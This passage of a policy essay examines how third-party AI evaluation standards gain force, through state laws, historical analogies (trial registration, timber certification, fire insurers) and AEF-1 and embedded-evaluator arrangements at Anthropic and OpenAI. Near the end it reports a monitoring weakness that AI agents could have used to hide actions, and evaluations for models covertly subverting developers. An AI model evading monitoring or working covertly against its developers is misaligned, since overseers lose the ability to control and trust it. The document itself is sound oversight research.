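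SB 315 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Corvane called a model "thoroughly tested" after four days of testing, the attorney general could cite evaluators' published standards as evidence that the phrase was misleading. This might be the most useful provision for outside communities, because the state could penalize developers for misusing terms that those communities define.

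California's SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces its versions. In an early one, private bodies would have certified models, and a certified developer that was sued would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A later version would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, still listed the commission and its safety standards as the bill's subject.

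The bill no longer contained either idea when the governor signed it on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, and the agency decides whether they qualify. The agency must consider existing standards from governments, standards organisations, auditors and AI companies, and set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It will have procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest.

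No developer has to hire one of these organisations. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments, which is fair if "framework" means a way of choosing assessors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This is close to the approach in *The T.J. Hooper* and better for injured people than the presumption in the bill's early version.

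AB 1405 regulates auditors directly. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the AI audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They must turn down an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This wording would cover a case like Accenture's more clearly than the Illinois phrase does. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the requirements, so the accounting profession's own rules would partly replace AB 1405's for them.

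New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they don't need an outside audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates pushed for compulsory audits in both California and New York, but that neither state's final law included them.

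These state laws might not last in their present form. Illinois passed SB 315 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law that regulates AI developers, and the federal government has preferred voluntary steps such as the White House accord. Congress could override the states, because, in Hart's terms, the rule of recognition that makes SB 315 law also lets a valid federal statute displace it. Illinois will also let developers comply by following a designated federal law, or even a federal guidance document, if the federal requirements are at least roughly equivalent and include independent audits. A developer that chose this option and then failed to follow the federal document would be violating Illinois law, so federal guidance that isn't otherwise binding could become binding in Illinois, but only on developers that opted in.

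### Public guidance that binds no one

Government bodies also publish evaluation guidance that developers and evaluators are free to ignore. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, advises third-party evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, and to check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. It recommends scoring every model the same way but allows prompts to differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators who adjust their method between runs are advised to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

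Most of this is sensible, and evaluators could use it as a checklist. But the document covers only automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. Even if a legislature made it compulsory, many of the most important questions about a dangerous model would remain unanswered.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a more general standard. NIST avoided technical detail because the field was changing too fast, and wanted to settle terms and help organisations choose suitable methods. It reserved "testing" for strictly specified, repeatable procedures and used "evaluation" for a wider range of methods. By these definitions, an expert's improvised attempts to break a model's safeguards could be part of an evaluation but would hardly be a test.

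The outline would need to pass through several stages before it could bind a developer in law. NIST would turn it into a draft, which a private American committee would have to propose to ISO and IEC. The international subcommittee would then have to take it up and reach consensus on a text. The resulting standard would still be voluntary until a legislature, regulator or contract made it compulsory.

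Both documents could matter sooner as evidence. The European Union belongs to the network that published the best-practice guide, so the AI Office might well consult the guide when it decides what the state of the art is. Illinois requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A developer could choose not to follow a future ISO standard on testing, but leaving the standard out of that description would be awkward.

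### Borrowed criteria

Critics of this view can point out that lawmakers keep borrowing criteria from others. Illinois requires audits to meet "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Similar words in the state's 2003 law on public audits refer to the standards of an established accounting profession, but no profession has yet settled what a generally accepted audit of frontier AI safety involves. California's agency must look at existing standards before it writes its own criteria, and the EU relies on a "state of the art" that researchers and companies create. If the law works only because evaluators have written decent standards, it seems odd to claim that evaluators can't bind anyone.

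Lawmakers have good reasons to borrow evaluation standards rather than write their own. The science of evaluation is unsettled, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that people also disagree about what the main risks are. A legislature that wrote its own tests into a statute in 2025 might have chosen SWE-bench Verified, and would have needed to amend the law a year later.

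Defenders reply that borrowing leaves the final decision with public bodies. A court that uses a medical guideline to decide whether a surgeon was careless can still find the guideline out of date or too lenient. Similarly, the California agency can reject a verifier's methods, and the Commission can decide that a popular test isn't good enough. Evaluators supply much of the content, but their standard becomes legally binding only when a public body adopts or applies it.

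This reply is strongest where a public body has the expertise and the power to disagree with the people it borrows from. The Commission can appoint its own experts and demand access to a model. Illinois is in a weaker position. Its attorney general can sue over a missing or inadequate audit, but the Act doesn't tell any agency to write criteria for a good one. The developer chooses the auditor, who will probably decide what best practice means, at least until somebody challenges that interpretation in court. From 2029 a state agency must report every year on how the Act is working and may recommend changes, so the legislature could fill the gap later.

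Public bodies can also take their standards from developers. Illinois and California law refer to "industry-consensus best practices", and the developers' association would be an obvious source. A state could then enforce the rules that developers would have accepted anyway, which is the outcome supporters of the consent view wanted.

MultiState points out that the 2028 start date gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the expertise that Illinois audits will need. If evaluators can agree on a clear and workable standard in that time, the first auditors can use it. Otherwise, they will probably take their criteria from accounting firms or the developers.

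## When private standards bound companies in other industries

Private groups in several industries have made rules binding in practice that no law imposed and that companies never wanted. The companies complied because refusing meant losing something they cared about. In German boiler inspection, by contrast, the businesses wrote the rules for themselves.

| Case | Who wrote the standard | Did the companies agree first? | What refusal could cost |
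|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of medical trials, 2004 | Editors of 11 medical journals | No, many resisted | Publication in those journals |
| Forest certification, 1993 | Environmentalists, community leaders and some businesses | Only some of them | Sales to large retailers |
| Electrical safety testing, 1894 | A laboratory that fire insurers funded | Insurers didn't need their agreement | Sales to customers who wanted fire insurance |
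| Steam-boiler inspection, 1860s | An association of business owners | Yes | Probably the association's insurance |

### Medical journals and unregistered trials

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the three that went well. Doctors who read all the published research will think the drug works better than it does. A public register of trials makes the omission harder to hide, because anyone can see that seven other trials took place.

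In September 2004, the editors of 11 medical journals, among them *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if it was in a public register. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Clinical Trial Registration* required new trials from July 2005 to register by the time they enrolled their first patient, and gave trials already under way until 13 September 2005. The editors wrote, "We speak only for ourselves," but encouraged other journals to adopt similar rules.

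The editors expected companies to object that registration would cause delays and reveal their research plans to competitors. Drug companies and researchers did resist at first, on much the same grounds, according to Bhatt's *Registration of clinical trials* (2008). The companies didn't oppose all disclosure, though. BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) mentions that the American industry association had already announced its own trials database and was about to launch it.

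Under the editors' rule, a company had to register a trial before it knew the result. To keep the option of publishing a success in a leading journal, it therefore had to reveal the existence of a trial that might fail. Because registering takes little effort compared with running a trial, refusing made sense mainly for trials that a company was sure it would never want to publish.

The effect was quick. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 trials in the US government's register on 20 May and 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73%. Much of the increase came in the weeks around the September deadline. The number of companies registering trials rose from 328 to 575, and by October they included all of the top 20 drug companies by US sales.

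American law already required registration for some drug trials, those testing treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions under a federal permit for experimental drugs. But companies also registered many more trials outside the permit system, which the law didn't cover, with the number rising from 77 to 1,348. Registered trials of treatments by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose even more steeply, from 273 to 4,825. This would make sense if the editors' power came from controlling publication, which academics depend on heavily. New entries in a Japanese register also peaked around September 2005, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. They then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, perhaps partly because the deadline had cleared a backlog.

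Some companies did as little as they could. In May, 91% of Merck's entries gave a vague phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Merck had corrected nearly all of them by October, but 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's entries and 11% of Pfizer's were still uninformative. The editors also wanted to know each trial's main outcome measure, since researchers who choose it after the trial can pick whichever looks best. This field was optional in the register, and companies left it blank for 24% of the trials they added between May and October. Novartis filled it in for only 8 of 239.

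Later evidence is less encouraging. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, combined 40 studies covering 8,773 published trials. They estimated that 53% of such trials were registered and that only 20% were registered in advance, as the editors' rule requires. The registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015 and was higher for trials with industry support. Companies therefore seem to have followed the rule more often than other researchers, although by then American law also covered many of their trials.

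Researchers who break the rule can often publish elsewhere. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to the British journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Journals eventually published 155 of them (88%), including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. *The BMJ* had asked researchers whether they registered in advance, and of the 72 late registrants who answered, 60 incorrectly said yes. *The BMJ*'s editors had already flagged these trials as suspect, so the figures don't show how common violations are, but they do show that a strict journal can't achieve much if others don't check. Corvane, the invented developer, could similarly avoid a strict evaluator by going to a less strict one.

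### What the 2007 law added

In 2007 Congress required many trials of drugs and medical devices to be registered. Bhatt credits the general shift from voluntary to compulsory registration mainly to the journals and to vigilant academics, so the editors' private rule may have helped bring about the law.

Under the law and a 2016 regulation, sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The registration deadline is slightly looser than the journals', but the editors' 2004 rule didn't require sponsors to report results.

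Many sponsors ignore the duty to report trial results. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, said in 2026 that the register had no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under this duty. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reported in April that the agency had never collected one. The FDA issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021, fourteen years after Congress passed the law. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight notices by July 2026. Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* reported that the agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October.

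The FDA is enforcing a harder duty than the journals did, because publishing a bad result can hurt a company more than admitting that a trial exists, so it would be unfair to conclude that the journals did better than the law. Still, although the duty to publish results is clearly binding in law, it is only weakly binding in practice, at least for sponsors who aren't troubled by a reminder. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register in July 2024 fell outside the 2007 law's requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Many of these are observational studies, which the journals' rule doesn't cover either, but the wish to publish was probably an important reason for registering the others.

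### Retailers and the rival forest labels

In forestry, the pressure to follow a private standard came from shops. Governments left the Rio Earth Summit of 1992 without a deal on deforestation, so some businesses, community leaders and environmentalists set up a body of their own, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). It sets rules for managing forests, and producers that pass an inspection may put its label on their wood. FSC US's *Our History* dates the first assembly to 1993 and describes the scheme as voluntary and market-based.

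Most producers had little reason to seek certification. SEJ, the American Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that it was costly and generally didn't let companies charge more. In August 1999 the retailer Home Depot, which sold close to 10% of the world's lumber (BuildingGreen, 1999), promised to give preference to wood from well-managed forests. Ron Jarvis, one of its managers, said Home Depot couldn't inspect forests all over the world, so it relied on FSC certification. By 2003 large European chains such as OBI in Germany and B&Q in Britain also supported the label, according to DIY International's *Certified timber in DIY stores* (2003).

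The American forest industry's trade association developed its own label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), and European forest owners set up another, called PEFC. Home Depot's 1999 statement didn't require certificates to come from the FSC, so the chain could accept these rivals. It now recognises all three, according to Sustainability Magazine's *How The Home Depot Became a Leader in Sustainable Forestry*. Since 2018 it has required FSC certification for wood from the regions most at risk of deforestation, such as the Amazon and Congo basins.

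Many producers can therefore sell to Home Depot without accepting the FSC's rules. Environmentalists may still have gained something, because producers may have improved their own rules to compete. BuildingGreen's *Certified Wood* asks whether SFI's revised standard is now as good as the FSC's on the most important issues. If it is, the FSC got much of what it wanted in how forests are managed, even though it lost some control over the market.

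FSC's *Our History* claims a network of more than 150 million hectares of forest. This figure measures how widely producers adopted the label rather than how much they changed their practices. A forest manager who already meets the standard can get a certificate without changing anything, just as an AI developer can have a perfect record on rules it would have followed anyway. To find the label's effect, researchers would need to compare certified forests with similar uncertified ones.

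AI developers could respond to outside standards much as the timber producers did. If customers ask only for "an independent evaluation", the developers' association could write a looser standard and describe tests that meet it as independent. A customer that wants the evaluators' standard would have to name it in the contract and refuse substitutes.

### Fire insurers and boiler owners

An insurer has a stronger reason than a shop to care whether a test works, because the insurer pays when the test misses a hazard. In 1893 the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill inspected installations at the Chicago World's Fair for fire insurers. In 1894 he used insurers' money to open a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Its UL mark still appears on many electrical products.

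Insurers could put pressure on manufacturers that ignored the laboratory by charging more to customers who used untested products. Suppose a warehouse with untested wiring has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would cost $500,000, and tested wiring reduces the chance to 0.4%. The expected loss falls from $5,000 to $2,000 a year. An insurer can offer a discount of up to $3,000 for tested wiring without losing money, which gives the warehouse's owner a reason to look for the laboratory's mark. The number of fires the mark has prevented is much harder to estimate, because wiring rules and building methods also changed over the same decades.

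The German boiler owners needed less outside pressure. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an explosion at a brewery in 1865 that killed one person and injured several others. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now test cars, medical devices and much else. This growth suggests that businesses found inspection useful, but it doesn't show how many explosions inspection prevented.

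The boiler case supports the view that standards work best when companies accept them, but AI developers have less reason than boiler owners to set up a strict inspection body for themselves. A boiler explosion wrecks the owner's building and interrupts his business, so he benefits from a good inspection even if he cares about nobody else. If criminals use Corvane's model to shut down a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients.

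Koivula and Tlaie want developers to do something similar anyway. They propose a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start and an independent nonprofit would run. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, rather than the developer, would choose and pay the assessors. This would remove much of the evaluators' bargaining problem, since a demanding evaluator would no longer risk losing its client. The fund would still need the developers' agreement, and a developer that expected bad results would have the least reason to join.

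### Who could withhold something from an AI developer?

The editors, retailers and insurers each controlled something that companies wanted and couldn't easily replace. Without that leverage, recognition of the standard wasn't enough. In 2004, when trial registration was still largely voluntary, the editors observed that registers contained only a small proportion of trials. A year later, after the editors made registration a condition of publication, thousands of researchers registered trials within weeks.

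Large buyers are probably in the best position to do the same for AI models. A bank or hospital group can make an evaluation standard a condition of purchase, and a government can do this as a customer without passing a law. But Home Depot could turn to many other sawmills, while AI buyers have only a few frontier developers to choose from, and all of them might refuse.

Home Depot promised only a preference, which suggests a way around this problem. A hospital group choosing between two similar models could favour the one with the longer and better documented outside test, even if neither test met the full standard. Both developers would have a reason to improve, and the hospital would still get a model. This would work better with a standard that has several levels, like the four assurance levels for audits, than with a single pass mark.

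Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could reward testing with lower premiums, but they warn that the risks from AI are more systemic and global than those of, for example, the car industry. Systemic risk makes claims harder to predict. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a given year. It can expect about 10 claims in most years and set its prices accordingly. Now suppose it covers 10,000 companies that all rely on the same AI model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flaw that harms all of them. The average is still 10 claims a year, but the insurer will usually get none and will occasionally get 10,000 at once.

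An insurer might cap or exclude losses of this kind, and then couldn't use a discount to encourage better tests. It would also need to estimate how much a longer evaluation reduces the risk, which is as hard for an insurer as for a court. Koivula and Tlaie think stronger liability laws are also necessary. A developer that rarely has to pay for harm has little need for insurance, so an insurer's conditions won't matter much to it.

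Cloud platforms could also enforce a standard by refusing to list any model that hasn't had an adequate outside test. Many businesses use AI models through platforms such as those run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a few such decisions could affect thousands of customers. But these companies sell access to the models, and some build their own or have invested in developers, so they aren't neutral. A developer can also bypass the platforms by selling directly to customers.

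Journals and conferences have less power over AI developers than they had over drug companies. Doctors look to journals for evidence about drugs, but an AI developer can publish a system card on its own website and release the model the same day. Conferences could still improve academic evaluation by requiring statistical tests in the benchmark papers they accept. Most of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used none. Such a requirement would bind researchers who want to publish, including those at AI companies, but it would not constrain the companies' decisions to release models.

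Ordinary users are probably the weakest enforcers. They can leave a developer, but few will read about how it tested a model, and each subscription is worth very little to the company. In the timber trade, too, certified wood generally didn't earn producers a higher price, which suggests that shoppers weren't willing to pay much for the label. It took a large retailer to give producers a strong incentive to certify their wood. Users might have more influence by pressing their employers or public services to buy carefully.

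Whoever sets the condition, such as a large buyer, could also copy the editors' timing and count an outside test only if the evaluator had listed it in a public register before it began, with its main measures and the date when the results were due. If Corvane then commissioned five tests and quoted only the best one, customers could see that the others existed. Corvane might object that an early entry would reveal an unreleased model to competitors. The evaluator could list the model under a code name until its release, but would still have to state the main measures, which many drug companies left blank.

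## AEF-1, an evaluators' standard tested on developers

Evaluators of AI models have a lot of control over what they write about their own tests, and AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, uses that control. But evaluators have no power over developers comparable to a medical journal's power to refuse to publish a trial.

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, hosted the Forum's public launch in San Diego. Its invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, described a network of independent evaluation organisations and promised a new standard. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance, and SecureBio, another member, says it helped develop the standard. In September 2026 the Forum pointed to early adoption by SecureBio, METR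 and Transluce, all of them evaluators, and named no developer that had adopted it.

### What AEF-1 requires

In the critical review *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a document of about 19 pages with a checklist near the end. He quotes two of its conditions: that "the system provider" (usually the developer) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest.

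An evaluator can tell whether a finished evaluation meets both conditions without asking what the developer thinks of AEF-1. If Corvane, the invented developer, controlled the budget of the evaluator Lowfield, Lowfield's test would fail the first condition. The second condition requires only disclosure. If one of Corvane's competitors owned shares in Lowfield, Lowfield would have to report this, but the shares alone wouldn't disqualify the test. A test can therefore comply with AEF-1 and still involve a conflict of interest that a reader finds troubling.

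SecureBio's account of how it follows AEF-1 gives a fuller picture of the other conditions.

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio tests versions of a model that are as close as possible to the one the public will get. It also asks for a version without safety training or filters, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. If its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in its public report.
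- **Conflicts of interest.** A developer may cover the costs of a test, but the money can't depend on the results. Every public report states whether SecureBio received funding.
- **Autonomy.** SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its own report. The developer sees the report before publication.
- **Transparency.** Readers learn which versions SecureBio tested and how long it had them. If the time or access was insufficient, they also learn how this probably affected its judgement of the risk.
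- **Sensitive information.** When SecureBio removes something from a report, it states whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

Under further rules of its own, SecureBio puts distinctive pieces of text, called "canary strings", into its test materials and checks whether its tasks have leaked into public sources. When the results are suitable for the public, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

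### Disclosure instead of consent

An evaluator can adopt AEF-1 without the developer signing it. The evaluator negotiates the best terms it can get, runs the test, and publishes its answers to the checklist. If the developer refused something important, the answers show it. The developer still has to allow publication, but that is a much smaller concession than accepting every condition.

Disclosure might also push developers to offer better terms. Suppose four developers give outside testers 20, 15, 10 and 5 days. Readers who can't tell them apart assume each gives the average, 12.5 days. The developer that gives 20 days is better than readers think, so it lets its evaluator publish the figure. The other three now average 10 days, so the developer that gives 15 gains by publishing too. That leaves an average of 7.5 for the last two, and the developer that gives 10 also publishes. Only the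 developer that gives 5 days stays silent, and readers can infer from its silence that it gives the least time.

This reasoning assumes that readers notice a missing checklist and think less of the developer. If they treat "independently tested" as sufficient, the developer that gives 20 days gains nothing by publishing, and the process never starts. The developer that gives 5 days could also hire an evaluator that doesn't use AEF-1. That evaluator's report would contain no checklist, and few readers would know to expect one.

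### When the testers get too little time

The time an evaluator gets with a model is the clearest example of what AEF-1 can and can't do. Suppose Lowfield has adopted the standard and asks Corvane for 20 business days with an unreleased model, the minimum that one of the January 2026 access proposals recommends. Corvane agrees to eight but delivers the model two days late. Lowfield runs only its automated biology tests and drops a long study of whether the model helps novices plan laboratory work. In its report, Lowfield states that it had six days, names the study it dropped, and concludes that it can't judge how much the model would help a novice.

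Here AEF-1 binds by defining what counts as sufficient access. Corvane may sincerely believe that six days were plenty, but that doesn't make Lowfield's access sufficient under the standard. The definition also gives readers more information than a label such as "open evaluation" would, because the report identifies the question nobody answered.

Whether Corvane had a reason to give the testers more time depends on what the dropped study could have revealed. If the model is much better at biology than earlier ones, the study would have been well worth a delay of two or three weeks. AEF-1 strengthens this reason even though Corvane never accepted the standard. Corvane sees the report before publication, so it knows that an important question is still open. If it releases the model anyway, it can't later claim it thought the testers had covered everything.

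A standard that works through disclosure puts much of its practical burden on the evaluators who follow it. Corvane probably faces nothing worse from AEF-1 than an awkward paragraph. Lowfield may be affected more, because it has to write that paragraph about a company whose next model it hopes to test. A less careful evaluator could have described the same six days as "an extensive assessment".

AEF-1 doesn't legally bind Corvane. Lowfield might have a claim over the two missing days, but only because the contract promised eight. If Corvane advertised the model as fully tested for biological risks, though, Lowfield's report would show that Corvane knew otherwise, which could matter under a ban on misleading safety claims like the one in Illinois.

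### Three published uses

METR used AEF-1 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, which assessed companies rather than particular models and had no launch deadline. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. It also gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new releases. This takes away one of the developers' bargaining advantages, because they can't require METR to finish before a launch.

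The terms of publication are harder to assess. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. SecureBio lets developers protect confidential information but not hide unfavourable findings, yet some information is both confidential and unfavourable. If a company monitors only half of its AI agents, for example, that figure could be both. The company could withhold approval for either reason, and readers can allow for the gap only if the report notes the omission.

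Transluce's report on how models behave in mental health conversations is a simpler case. One of the models it covered, GPT-4o, had been public for a long time, so Transluce didn't need early access. When an evaluator works with a public product, AEF-1 mainly governs the evaluator's own conduct.

The third case shows that the checklist's exact wording matters. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR answered "No", correctly, since a person in job talks isn't yet an employee. But a reader who looked only at that answer would have missed a serious conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman lists this among several loopholes in AEF-1.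 He cites METR's own disclosures as his source, so METR evidently disclosed more than the question required.

METR answered the questions about its own staff, and anyone who distrusts the assessment because of the job talks can discount it. Neither depended on Anthropic's views on AEF-1. But the assessment relied on Anthropic's cooperation, so Anthropic had to agree to it, and AEF-1 gave METR no power to insist.

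### Conditions for evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, can see more than a tester with a few days' access to a finished model, but they also depend on the developer for much more. OpenAI tried a small version of this arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026, before any developer had made a public pledge about it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the trial. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and required them to use its devices, which never left the premises.

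The two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI got a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The pilot is good evidence that inside access helps to find problems, but it also shows that a developer can learn much more from an embedded evaluation than outsiders do.

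On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, and Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture the same day. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

The letter's five minimum conditions would forbid some relationships that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules only require evaluators to disclose.

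| The letter's condition | Anthropic and Accenture, September | OpenAI's four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership by frontier companies, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings | Accenture has a business group built around Anthropic's models | Anthropic has invested in one assessor, Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise, across a range of risks | One at first, with others to follow | Four, all working on alignment and safeguards |
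| Published methods, findings and evidence, with narrow and temporary redactions | Reporting rules still open | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic pays Accenture directly | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | "Comparable to an employee's" | Selected materials, approved staff, no internal Slack |

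### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement seems to break the first condition. In December 2025 the company announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also set up a dedicated practice to help businesses use the models. This clearly seems to qualify as "significant commercial business".

The rule about other business matters even if the fee for the evaluation is fixed. Suppose Accenture earns $50 million a year from evaluating Claude, whatever it finds, and $500 million from helping customers to use Claude. A report of serious safety problems wouldn't reduce the fee, but it might drive away some of those customers, and losing a tenth of that revenue would cancel out the fee. These figures are invented, and the real ones may be less worrying. Accenture's evaluators may be entirely honest, but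 readers can't check this, and an independent evaluator is supposed to spare them the need to.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) cites Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice as a reason for the choice. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, far more than a small nonprofit could spend. On this view, Accenture's useful experience comes from the same kind of commercial work that makes it less independent.

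Anthropic seems to agree with the signatories about funding in the long run. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". It was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic expected to name other evaluators within weeks. So it could still meet the second condition, and perhaps part of the fourth.

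Anthropic promised to let evaluators see models in training and its decisions about how it builds and releases them, and hear employees' opinions first hand. This is close to the fifth condition, but the letter refers to highly privileged employees, specifically senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments. Other employees, such as new sales staff, probably can't look at a training run.

### OpenAI's four assessors

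OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo will look for signs that models could work covertly against their developers. METR will examine the systems that monitor models and OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training.

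Four organisations with different methods meet much of the letter's second condition. But their jobs barely overlap, so readers will rarely be able to compare two evaluators' answers to the same question. This first phase also leaves out biological-risk specialists such as SecureBio.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

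1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer, but they still fall short of the letter, which would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security or privacy.

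The rules about conversations are stricter. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not that monitoring had been off for a week. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because an engineer's remark could be mistaken. But OpenAI could correct mistakes without having the power to keep true remarks out of the report.

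Access to people is limited too. OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees, and if anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought talking to employees was important because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

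OpenAI could argue that its terms follow the standard's wording more closely than they appear to. The fifth condition asks for privileged access "for the purposes of their evaluations", and OpenAI gives access according to what each evaluation needs. Apollo may not need to read every message in the company to assess four claims about subversion. But this defence works only if the evaluator had real influence over the purpose. METR may set its own priorities, but only within the agreed training run. If the worst behaviour occurred in another run, METR would have little chance of finding it. The best argument for broader access is that an evaluator can't request a document it doesn't know exists.

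Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for two outside evaluators, made a similar complaint about scope. He argued that embedded auditing will fall short if a company hires auditors for one narrow task and withholds the access that its own staff have. OpenAI had recently fired him and two colleagues who worked on safety. That may give him a grievance, but it doesn't affect the comparison between Altman's promise and Apollo's published terms. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion about the promise, though he praised the choice of evaluators and the questions they would study.

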